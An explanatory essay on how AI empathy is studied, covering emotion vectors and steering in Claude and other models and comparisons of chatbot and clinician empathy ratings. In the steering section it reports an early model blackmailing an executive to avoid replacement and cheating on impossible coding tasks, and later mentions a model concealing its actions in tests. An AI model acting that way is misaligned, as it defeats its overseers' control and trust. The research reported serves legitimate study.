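*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) examines how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, represents emotions. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "smug" and "grief-stricken", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions barred the model from naming the emotion, so it had to convey the feeling through what the characters did, thought and said. In one story about nervousness, an athlete outside the coach's office keeps wiping sweaty palms on their jeans.

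The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. For each emotion $e$, the researchers averaged the activations over all the stories about it, starting from the 50th piece of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all emotions:

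$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, which averaged 3 and 1 in sad stories but 1 and 1 across all stories. The result for "sad" would be (2, 0), meaning that sadness raises the first number and doesn't change the second. Finally, the researchers removed the part of each result that also varied strongly in emotionally neutral dialogues. The remainder was an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to one emotion.

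Cosine similarity measures how closely two such directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers used it to compare the vectors with one another and with the model's activity as it read a message.

The 171 vectors are arranged much like the emotions in psychologists' studies of human ratings. They differ mainly in valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and their positions correlate with human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the emotion words alone might produce a similar arrangement. A vector that responds to the meaning of a message when its words hardly change would be better evidence.

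They tested this with messages about a painkiller. A user writes that they took some Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and only the dose varies. As it rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great, says the pain is all gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector is much more active in the model's later layers when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000. A system that matched the user's mood, as M-Path did, would have been cheerful too. Claude's response depends on combining the dose with what the model has learned about the drug, a kind of appraisal that nobody had to program.

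### Testing for cause

An active vector might still be a by-product with no influence on the reply. Researchers test for this by steering, which means adding the vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_e$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value suppresses the emotion. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model how an unspecified man felt, the unsteered model described him as frustrated. With the "sad" vector added, it described him sitting in an empty room with his head bowed.

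Steering also changed which activities the model chose. The researchers had it compare 64 activities in pairs. Without steering, comforting someone who is struggling ranked sixth. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity made it less likely to choose that activity, and adding the "blissful" vector made it more likely.

In 22% of runs of one test, an early version of the model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%. The same vector made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. So the tone of a text doesn't reliably show which vectors influenced it.

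These experiments show what a vector can do when researchers impose it. They are weaker evidence of what it contributes to an ordinary reply, where it may be less active and other parts of the network may produce some of the same effects.

### Whose emotion is it?

Empathy requires a model to represent both that someone in a conversation is sad and who that is. The story vectors weren't enough to show whether Claude does this, because in many exchanges the user's emotion is similar to the emotion a suitable reply would express. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had a model write dialogues in which a person and an AI were each randomly assigned an emotion, so that an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. They then computed four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was to speak.

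| | During the user's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The cells with the same label match. If the model had one representation for the user's sadness and another for the assistant's, the two cells in each row would match instead. The vectors for the user's emotion during the user's turn were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn, and the two other-speaker sets also resembled each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal.

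Similarly, the words "I" and "you" refer to different people depending on who is talking. Sofroniew and colleagues found much the same vectors when they replaced the user and the assistant with two generic characters, or presented the dialogue as a story the assistant was telling. They found no emotion vectors reserved for the assistant, though they can't rule them out.

This arrangement partly resembles both theories of human empathy. When the model reads the dog owner's message, the owner is the present speaker, so the model represents their sadness in nearly the same direction as it would the assistant's own sadness if the assistant were writing something sad. This overlap resembles the shared representations of the perception-action model. Once the reply begins, the assistant becomes the present speaker and the model represents the owner's sadness in a different direction, so it can represent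 a sad owner and a calm assistant at the same time with little interference. This is a simple form of the self-other distinction, which Decety and Jackson treat as a separate component of empathy.

The comparison with people fails on the idea of a "self". A woman who sees her friend's crushed finger has one body and one point of view throughout. The model uses the present-speaker vectors for whoever is talking, including invented characters, so these results don't show that the assistant's emotions are its own.

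The other-speaker vectors also seem to include part of a reaction to the other person. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model the greeting "Hi, Claude", which expresses no particular emotion, and steered its answer with different vectors. With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", the assistant wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help, while with the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it told the user that they were safe. The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology, and the one for "nervous" produced reassurance and an offer of help. Since the greeting was always the same, the vectors must have caused the differences. But some results made less sense. For example, the other-speaker vector for "calm" led to a sarcastic outburst about people who say they are just friends.

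The researchers also checked which present-speaker vectors were most similar to each other-speaker vector. For an angry other speaker, the closest are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For a frightened one, they include "valiant" and "vigilant" but also "afraid", which could be a trace of emotional contagion. For a nervous one, they are "impatient" and "grumpy", although steering with the "nervous" other-speaker vector had produced reassurance. For a happy one, they include "disgusted" and "horrified". None of the similarities is above 0.36, so they are a poor guide to how the model would react.

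Across the whole set of emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (a correlation of −0.47), while valence showed no such relationship. This fits an assistant that answers panic calmly. But Claude wrote the dialogues, and it may have written more convincing ones when the two assigned emotions made a natural pair. The vectors would then partly reflect how Claude expects conversations to go.

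*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that each of 25 models had a direction for pain that responded both to a speaker's own pain and to someone else's, but more strongly to the speaker's own. Some brain regions in Singer's experiment also responded to both kinds of pain. In Claude, however, the other speaker's emotion has a separate direction. This difference could come from the methods, since one study used sentences about pain and the other used dialogues in which two people have emotions at once.

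### Just before the condolences

One of the test messages Sofroniew and colleagues used begins "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together", and the owner adds that they don't know what to do with the dog's things. The researchers measured the vectors just before the reply, when the model had processed the whole message. The "sad" vector was active, as they expected. The "loving" vector was active too, as it was for the other eleven messages in the set, which ranged from a child's first steps to a break-in.

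To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's planned response, the researchers wrote eight more messages for which the two should differ. In one, the user complains that the last answer was useless. In another, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The emotions active at the end of the message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those active just before the reply, and the emotions just before the reply better predicted its emotional content. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became much more active between the two points.

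The vector may partly represent a warm manner that the assistant adopts with everyone, rather than compassion. One of the eight messages was about honey from Egyptian tombs that is still edible after 3,000 years, a subject that doesn't call for comfort.

The vector's activity does vary within replies, though. When one user wrote in a confused way that suggested they might be unwell, the vector was suppressed during the businesslike parts of the output and active where the model wrote that it would be patient and helpful. In another of Anthropic's examples, the vector is active before and during a reply to someone who says everything is terrible. Subtracting the vector during the reply to the dog owner would directly test whether the warmth of the condolences depends on it. The closest evidence comes from tests of sycophancy, in which subtracting the vector made replies harsher and adding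 it made them more flattering.

Some of this warmth seems to have been present before the model was trained as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues also examined the model before that training. When a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions. The earlier version began by saying it was honored by the user's trust, while the finished one immediately expressed concern.

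Across many messages, the later training had made sombre emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active, and exuberant or spiteful ones less active. So developers mostly changed which of its already learned reactions the model tended to show, and didn't have to teach it what care looks like. For a grieving dog owner, a quieter manner is probably an improvement.

### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion matters most for the text Claude is processing or about to write. If the dog's owner asks for a funny story to take their mind off the dog, the vectors will track the emotions of the characters in the story. A friend who hears about the dog in the morning may still be sad at lunch, but the study found nothing equivalent in Claude.

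The model can still use earlier emotions through attention, a mechanism that draws information from relevant earlier parts of the text. In one experiment, a passage described two people with different emotions and later referred to one of them with a word such as "her". The vector for that person's emotion then became active again in the later layers. So if the owner asks twenty messages later where to donate a dog bed, the model can retrieve the loss from the earlier text, even if the vector for sadness hasn't stayed active in between.

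The researchers also looked for a hidden lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters had an emotion but often didn't express it. The classifier did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with hardly any emotional content, so they didn't trust it. A lasting state could still exist in a form their methods can't detect.

This search did find "emotion deflection" vectors, which are active when a speaker probably has an emotion but doesn't show it. The one for anger is active when people insist they aren't angry in situations where they might well be. Such a representation could help with a problem in EMMA and M-Path, which took a brave smile at face value. A text-based assistant can't see the smile, but it might detect hidden grief when an owner writes "I'm fine, honestly" an hour after the dog's death.

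### What changes between the message and the reply

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, followed emotions from message to reply in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose ten emotions from EmpatheticDialogues and trained a classifier to identify them from the model's activations, using 400 descriptions of situations for each emotion. At the best layer, the classifier was right 63.6% of the time on descriptions it hadn't seen, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words in the descriptions. The model's processing therefore added nine percentage points to the accuracy possible from the words alone.

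The researchers then had the model reply to 200 opening messages, 20 for each emotion. As it wrote, the model gave each emotion-related piece of the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as each of the other pieces. The researchers had identified these pieces by their similarity to the model's own directions for the ten emotions, so a human reader might have chosen different ones. The user's message as a whole received only 5.8% of the attention, and most of the rest went to instructions and formatting. Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not how that information affects the reply.

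Finally, Bollepally and colleagues measured how closely each message and reply matched the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies, and it fell in 77% of individual cases. The table shows the average change for each emotion.

| User's emotion | Change from message to reply |
|---|---|
| Furious | −0.269 |
| Angry | −0.229 |
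| Devastated | −0.166 |
| Afraid | −0.140 |
| Terrified | −0.135 |
| Anxious | −0.086 |
| Sad | −0.085 |
| Lonely | −0.077 |
| Hopeful | −0.017 |
| Grateful | +0.070 |

This measure gives higher scores to replies that mirror the user's emotions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised these emotions and then failed to respond to them. A reply that repeated the user's message word for word would show no drop. If someone is furious about a dent in their car door, an equally furious reply would score higher than a calm one that takes their side. EMMA's degree of empathy had the same weakness.

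The differences between emotions are roughly what you'd expect from a considerate listener, who shares people's gratitude, stays fairly close to their sadness and doesn't answer rage with rage. The pattern also fits the vectors in Claude, where another speaker's anger goes with "sorry" and high arousal in one speaker goes with low arousal in the other.

However, a model that had only learned to sound pleasant would produce much the same pattern. Bollepally and colleagues consider this possibility, especially because they had instructed the model to act as a medical assistant and reply in one or two sentences. "Devastated" wasn't the best-matching emotion for any of the 20 replies, which gives some reason for concern. One devastated user in the dataset had just found out that their uncle had hit their cat with his car two weeks earlier. A good reply to that message needn't sound devastated,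 but a platitude wouldn't sound devastated either, and the measure can't distinguish between them.

The measure may also miss the user's emotion. Its directions come from people's descriptions of their own situations, and the researchers processed each reply without the message it answered. If Llama represents another speaker's emotion in a separate direction, as Claude does, a reply that carefully addresses the user's anger could still score low because the replying speaker isn't angry.

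As Bollepally and colleagues suggest, comparing the model with human listeners would help, and EmpatheticDialogues already contains their replies. If those replies show a similar drop, the drop is probably a normal part of comforting people. The test should also include messages for which a soothing answer would be wrong. Someone whose landlord has kept their deposit for no reason may want others to be angry on their behalf, and a model that had only learned to calm people down would do badly on such a message.

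### Can researchers turn empathy up?

Some researchers have looked for directions that correspond to empathy itself rather than to separate emotions. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the empathy in a reply into three parts: emotional reactions, interpretations of what the person is going through, and questions that invite them to say more. In a reply to the dog owner, these might be "I'm so sorry", "the house must feel empty" and "what was he like?"

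They found a direction for each part in three models whose internals researchers can access. Adding a direction raised the score for its part in all three models, but it also affected the other parts. When they steered Llama to ask more questions, its score for emotional reactions fell, perhaps because the questions replaced expressions of sympathy.

Detecting a direction for empathy in a model may not let researchers control its empathy reliably. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) measured the gap in affective empathy between a model's replies to emotional messages and its replies to neutral ones. Adding a direction for affective empathy raised the score by about 26% of this gap in Qwen, 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. The scoring tools were too coarse to show whether steering affected cognitive empathy. Software produced all these scores, and Jisun didn't establish that people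 would notice a difference.

A model can use kind words without giving anything up, so in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) looked for something closer to empathic concern, a willingness to do a task less efficiently to meet a person's needs. A classifier detected this willingness almost perfectly in the activations of three models, including an "uncensored" one without the usual safety training. Steering the uncensored model towards empathy succeeded 94.4% of the time, while steering it away produced empty replies and fragments of code.

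Cadile concludes that models come to represent this kind of empathy without safety training. This is plausible because many stories contain people who stop what they are doing to help. But a model can represent a choice without being inclined to make it, just as a novelist can write both a neighbour who stops to help and one who drives past.

### Do other models have emotion vectors?

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction in the base version of Google's Gemma-2-27b, which hasn't been trained as an assistant. Using 205,200 new stories written by Claude, Hollowell found that the vectors' main dimension correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. Arousal matched human ratings only with the full set of 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count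 it as replicated.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 for valence in two smaller models. The arousal results depended heavily on which model had written the stories. Neither replication tested steering, but *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion vectors changed behaviour in models with as few as 124 million adjustable numbers.

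Hollowell's results support the idea that learning to predict text is enough to produce emotion vectors. They also confirm that the arrangement of the vectors proves little about understanding, because much of that arrangement was already present in the numbers the model assigns to individual words before its first layer processes them. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the present speaker's and the other speaker's emotions have separate directions. The evidence for that separation, the result most relevant to empathy, still comes from one model, studied by the company that makes it.

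### Emotions, situations or feelings?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its emotion vectors lead it to behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They stress that this doesn't imply that Claude experiences anything. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, compares the term to "memory", which people use for laptops without supposing that a laptop experiences remembering. The vectors would be poor evidence of feeling in any case, because they are active for the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the assistant's. An active "sad" vector may mean only that the model represents the user as sad.

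In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions. They might instead represent features of a situation, such as how few options are left or whether someone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters would also pick up the circumstances that make people desperate. Steering would then work by changing the kind of situation the model represents. This could explain why the "desperate" vector sometimes made Claude cheat without sounding desperate.

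Peiris proposes testing the idea on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that concealed its actions in some of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had analysed those episodes with other tools that detect more specific concepts, such as concealment. If the emotion vectors were inactive while concepts related to concealment were active, something the emotion vectors miss would be driving the behaviour.

The painkiller test fits Peiris's view quite well, since the "terrified" vector became active even though the user felt great. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion when they made their vectors, which counts somewhat against that view. But a writer who has to make a tenant happy about an eviction notice will add details until the happiness makes sense, so the situations in the stories must still have differed.

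Which view is right may not matter much for comforting people. As appraisal theories imply, a model that represents the loss of a pet after fourteen years can already predict grief in most owners. The two views make different predictions when people feel differently about the same event. If an owner wrote that they were mostly relieved, a model that tracked only the death would still respond as if they were heartbroken. Researchers could test this with pairs of messages that describe the same death in the same words and differ only in how the owner feels about it.

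## How is machine empathy measured, and how does it compare with people's?

Emotion vectors can help explain how a model produced a reply, but they don't measure how good the reply is. To compare a machine's empathy with a person's, researchers measure at least four things: how accurately it reads emotions, how much empathy its text expresses, how empathic it seems to people, and how it behaves over a whole conversation. In the best-known comparisons, people rate how empathic a single written reply to someone else seems. On that measure, language models usually beat people, including doctors and trained crisis responders.

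### What the measures can show

Suppose the dog owner types the news about the dog to a chatbot. An accuracy test would compare the emotion the chatbot names with the correct one, which someone has to decide first. The owner could say what they feel, but most tests rely on actors, experts or strangers for the right answer. Even a perfect score would be evidence only of cognitive empathy.

Other researchers score the text of the reply, many of them with EPITOME, a coding scheme that Ashish Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 for online mental health support. Coders rate emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations, the same three parts that Ha and colleagues tried to steer, as absent, weak or strong. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because it only claims understanding, while "the house must feel empty" is a strong one because it shows it. A program can learn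 to apply these codes to thousands of replies. But the codes measure what a reply expresses, not whether it suits the person, so ELIZA would have earned points for exploration just by asking questions.

Researchers measure perceived empathy with questionnaires. The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, which Matthias Schmidmaier and colleagues published in 2024, has ten statements for users to rate, some about the system's emotional responsiveness and others about understanding and trust. Patients rate human doctors on a similar questionnaire called CARE (Consultation and Relational Empathy), which has ten items scored from one to five. These scales can show that people felt understood, which is a large part of what they want from empathy, but not that they were understood, since ELIZA's users felt understood by a program that didn't understand them.

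Scoring a whole conversation can show things that scoring a single reply can't, such as whether a chatbot detects that its first attempt at comfort went wrong. But it also makes systems harder to compare, because even if two systems answer the same first message, the person's next message will depend on the reply they got.

The appropriate measure depends partly on how empathy is defined. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), health care usually defines it in cognitive terms, as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A machine can plausibly meet that definition, and most comparisons with people come from medicine.

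### Can a machine read a face?

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* (Nelson et al., 2025) tested three models on 672 photographs of 43 actors posing expressions such as anger, fear and calm. GPT-4o named the intended expression 86% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%, according to EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* GPT-4o and Gemini did about as well as people. All three models did best on happy faces and worst on frightened ones, which they often mistook for surprised.

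Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. The analyst firm AIMultiple had twelve models label emotions in images, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 64% right, Claude Fable 5 63% and GPT-5.6 Luna 53%. These figures can't be compared with Nelson's because the images were different, and the ten-point difference between Fable and Luna wasn't statistically significant. Some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, since the twelve models agreed closely that one supposedly frightened face was sad, giving that answer 47 times out of 60.

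Accuracy at recognising facial expressions depends heavily on the pictures used. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (2026) found average accuracy of about 74% on two sets of controlled images, 44% on a harder set and 36% on the hardest. All the general models it tested that handle both images and text were strongly biased towards "happy", and some almost never recognised fear, disgust or anger. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (2026) also reports a bias towards positive emotions in models judging acted gestures and voices.

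In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) make the more basic objection that a face often doesn't reveal what someone feels. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face for an emotion in only about 19% of the events that evoked it. Posed faces fit the expected patterns much better. An actor who has to look sad wants viewers to see sadness, while a sad person may be trying to hide it. Smiles are also unreliable. In one study, only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match smiled in the way that supposedly reveals real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time.

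A facial expression would also have to be *specific* to an emotion, so that people rarely make it when they feel something else. Most studies don't report how often that happens, but a made-up example shows why it matters. Suppose people are sad in 10% of video clips, and frown in 20% of the sad clips and 5% of the others. In 1,000 clips, people would frown in 20 of the 100 sad clips and 45 of the 900 others. A machine that labeled every frown as sadness would be right about only 31% of the frowns and would miss 80 of the sad clips, even though people in this example frown four times as often when sad.

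Nelson's results show that models can match faces to the emotions people associate with them. This is useful, since people do sometimes smile when happy, but it isn't the same as identifying how someone feels. Barrett and colleagues think faces have meaning, but that it depends on context. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* describes a more optimistic companion article, in which Alan Cowen and colleagues argue that people express more than 20 emotions through face, voice and body together, and that large-scale statistical models could map them. Both groups would give a machine more information than a photograph provides.

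### Emotions in words

Text usually contains more context, and language models do very well on written tests. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. This is good evidence of knowledge about emotions. But a test item contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a good listener may have to find them out. The dog owner, for example, may not mention that the dog had been in pain for months.

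There may also be no single right answer about which emotions a text expresses. In *Granularity paradox* (2026), five people labelled the emotions in texts using five different lists of emotions. Their agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Adding GPT-5 as a sixth labeller hardly changed these values for four of the lists, but agreement on the fifth, GoEmotions, fell from 0.44 to 0.38. GPT-5 thus disagreed with people only slightly more than they disagreed with one another. When human labels vary this much, a model's accuracy depends partly on whose labels the researchers use.

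### Doctors on Reddit

Much of the interest in comparing replies goes back to Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer to answer medical questions, and gave them to ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. For each question, three health professionals compared ChatGPT's answer with the doctor's without knowing which was which.

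The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's average empathy rating was 3.65, compared with 2.15 for the doctors. The evaluators considered 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, but only 4.6% of the doctors'. They also rated the chatbot's information as better.

One question came from someone who had splashed bleach in their eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if the person would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear what had happened, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that would need urgent attention and said blindness was unlikely. The chatbot's answer scored 4.67 for empathy and the doctor's scored 2.33. The doctor's answer contains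 most of what the person needed to know, but it reads as if the doctor wrote it in a hurry, which may well be true.

### Trained crisis responders

Crisis responders are a tougher comparison because comforting people is their job. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 raters. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and had GPT-4 produce five replies to each. Raters saw an AI reply and a human reply side by side, scored both for compassion from 1 to 5, and separately chose the better one.

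In the first two experiments, ten members of the public wrote the human replies, and the researchers used only those from the five people a panel had ranked most compassionate. In the third and fourth experiments, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies.

In the first experiment, the AI replies scored 4.08 for compassion and the human ones 3.50. To compare results from different scales, researchers often divide a gap like this by a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary:

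$$d = \frac{\text{average for AI} - \text{average for humans}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Here it was 0.73. (Because each rater scored both kinds of reply, the standard deviation in this case describes how much the *gap* varied between raters, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those from studies that calculate it differently.)

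The crisis responders' replies did no better, averaging 3.47 to the AI's 4.08. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI reply 74% of the time, an effect size of 1.02. The AI's advantage shrank but didn't disappear when raters knew the source. In all four experiments, the AI's lead in compassion was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

The fourth experiment was designed to find an explanation. Raters, who knew which replies came from AI, scored the AI higher than the crisis responders for understanding (an effect size of 0.51), validation (0.59) and especially caring (1.02). The questionnaire defined caring by features of the text, such as expressing emotion and offering support or comfort, so a high score doesn't mean the raters thought that GPT-4 cared about anyone.

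The five volunteers were a small sample of experts, and they had trained for phone calls, in which they can ask questions and hear how someone sounds. In a supplementary comparison, raters considered the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected members of the public. This suggests that crisis training doesn't teach people to write a single very compassionate paragraph, which is all the experiments tested.

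### Fifteen studies in health care

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with health workers, mostly on questions from real patients. In 13 studies, at least one chatbot got significantly higher empathy ratings than the health workers. The other two studies were both in dermatology.

They combined the results of 13 studies (not quite the same 13) and found an average effect size of 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This can be turned into a probability that a randomly chosen AI reply will seem more empathic than a randomly chosen human one. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the probability is

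$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For an effect size of 0.87, this is 73%, so the human reply would still win about a quarter of the time.

The average conceals a wide range of results, some of which the table shows.

| People who competed with ChatGPT | Effect size (positive favours AI) |
|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | 2.08 |
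| Doctors on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | 1.91 |
| Mental health professionals on social media | 0.97 |
| Reception nurses at a hospital | 0.79 |
| Internal medicine staff answering their own patients | 0.48 |
| Neurologists | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | −0.99 |

About 97% of the variation between the studies reflects real differences between them rather than chance. The average therefore depends heavily on which comparisons researchers made, and it would be a poor prediction for any particular clinic.

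The study of neurologists was the only one to use a validated questionnaire, the CARE scale. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on the scale, which runs from 10 to 50. This was the smallest advantage for AI among the combined studies. Most of the others asked a single question, such as how empathetic the response was. The answer to one question may mostly reflect a general impression of friendliness, which has less influence on answers to the CARE scale's ten more specific questions. But the neurology study used only four patient emails, so its small effect could have other causes.

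### Was the comparison fair?

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, compared the chatbot's answers with the doctors' in the Reddit study. Eleven students coded the answers to 65 of the questions for 13 features, without being told that any came from a chatbot. The largest difference was that the doctors' answers seemed far more rushed (an effect size of 1.82). The chatbot's answers also contained more signs of active listening (1.57), more validation of the patient's feelings (0.79) and somewhat more reassurance (0.44).

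Ruben and colleagues warn that these doctors probably don't represent doctors in general. They were answering strangers anonymously, in their spare time, with no continuing responsibility for them. Howcroft and colleagues found only two studies in which health workers replied to their own patients and could see the patients' records. These studies, in internal medicine and dermatology, had effect sizes of 0.48 and −0.99 (see table), both well below the average. Two studies can't establish that knowing the patient makes the difference, but we would expect results like these if it did.

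**Length may also explain the chatbot's advantage.** The doctors on Reddit wrote 52 words on average and the chatbot 211. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longer half of the doctors' answers, evaluators preferred the chatbot 71.4% of the time, and for the longest quarter, 62.0%. They concluded that the chatbot kept its advantage even against the longest answers. But the doctors' longest quarter started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168. The check therefore still mostly compared short answers with long ones, and the chatbot's lead shrank as the doctors' answers got longer.

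A study in Howcroft's review tested the effect of length more directly, using questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full answers seemed more empathic than those of the surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers didn't differ significantly from theirs.

Longer answers may deserve higher ratings when the extra detail helps the patient. But people also tend to read length as a sign of effort, which it is when a busy doctor writes 200 words. A chatbot can produce 200 words for anyone with almost no effort, so raters who reward length may be giving it credit for effort it didn't make.

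**In nearly all of this research, observers rated the empathy.** None of the raters in Howcroft's 15 studies had asked the questions themselves. Some were patients with a similar illness, but many were health professionals or students. In the Reddit study, the raters were co-authors, though they didn't know which answers were whose.

Observers with different backgrounds also seem to rate chatbots' answers as more empathic than doctors'. When Ruben and colleagues asked 1,454 members of the public to imagine that they were the patient, the chatbot's answers scored 3.25 for empathy and doctors' answers 2.60. This gap (an effect size of 0.56) is smaller than the one Ayers's evaluators found. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) describes a study in which 64 patients gave ChatGPT's answers 4.18 for empathy and doctors' answers 2.70. In a study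 of lupus, patients who rated answers in English preferred ChatGPT's by 1.32 points out of 10, but patients' ratings of answers in Chinese did not differ significantly.

Imagining being a patient is still different from being one. Someone paid a few pounds to read ten sad stories has time to compare the style of the replies, while the dog owner gets one reply, on a terrible day, and will know whether it fits what they meant. They might find a polished paragraph about their feelings comforting, or prefer a friend's "oh no, not Biscuit", which a stranger would probably rate as less compassionate.

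Using only text also leaves out much of what people do well. A doctor who leans forward and waits while a patient cries would get no credit for it in these studies. Howcroft and colleagues found no study in which raters listened to both a talking chatbot and health workers. In the one study that used speech, raters saw only the transcript. Howcroft and colleagues suggest testing voice systems in phone consultations, which make up 26% of appointments with general practitioners in Britain. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) measures empathy in models that handle sound and images as well as text.

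Howcroft and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that text-based AI is unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. The evidence consists of strangers' impressions of single replies, nearly all of them from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It does support the narrower claim that when people have to answer a stranger in writing, a language model will usually produce a reply that others find more empathic. This ability matters because health workers now answer many patients in writing. But the studies have hardly compared language models with someone who knows the patient, has time and can respond to what the patient says next.

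### Beyond the first reply

A reply that works once can fail when repeated. If a chatbot answers the dog owner's first message with "I'm so sorry, that must be incredibly hard", raters will probably give it a high score. If it begins the next five replies the same way, the owner may find them formulaic. The owner may also later need something other than sympathy, such as help deciding whether to tell their children today.

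*TherapyGym* (2026) tests chatbots in short conversations and scores them on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to judge human therapists. The scale covers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment in which patients learn to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It rates how well a therapist understands and gets on with the patient, but also practical skills such as agreeing an agenda and setting homework.

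Eight models played the therapist for ten simulated patients. Another model, o3-mini, played each patient, and Claude 3.7 scored each conversation after five turns on each side. Gemini had the highest average, followed by GPT-5 and DeepSeek. All the models did best on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, where Gemini scored 0.950 and 0.917 out of 1. They all did poorly on agendas and homework.

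This pattern fits the studies of single replies. The models sound understanding, but they are much weaker at organising a session so that it makes progress, which the earlier studies didn't measure. Some of this weakness may come from the test's limit of five turns. Therapists usually set homework at the end of a session that lasts most of an hour, and a model with five turns may not reach that point. But the limit doesn't explain why the models are weak at setting an agenda, which should happen at the start of a session.

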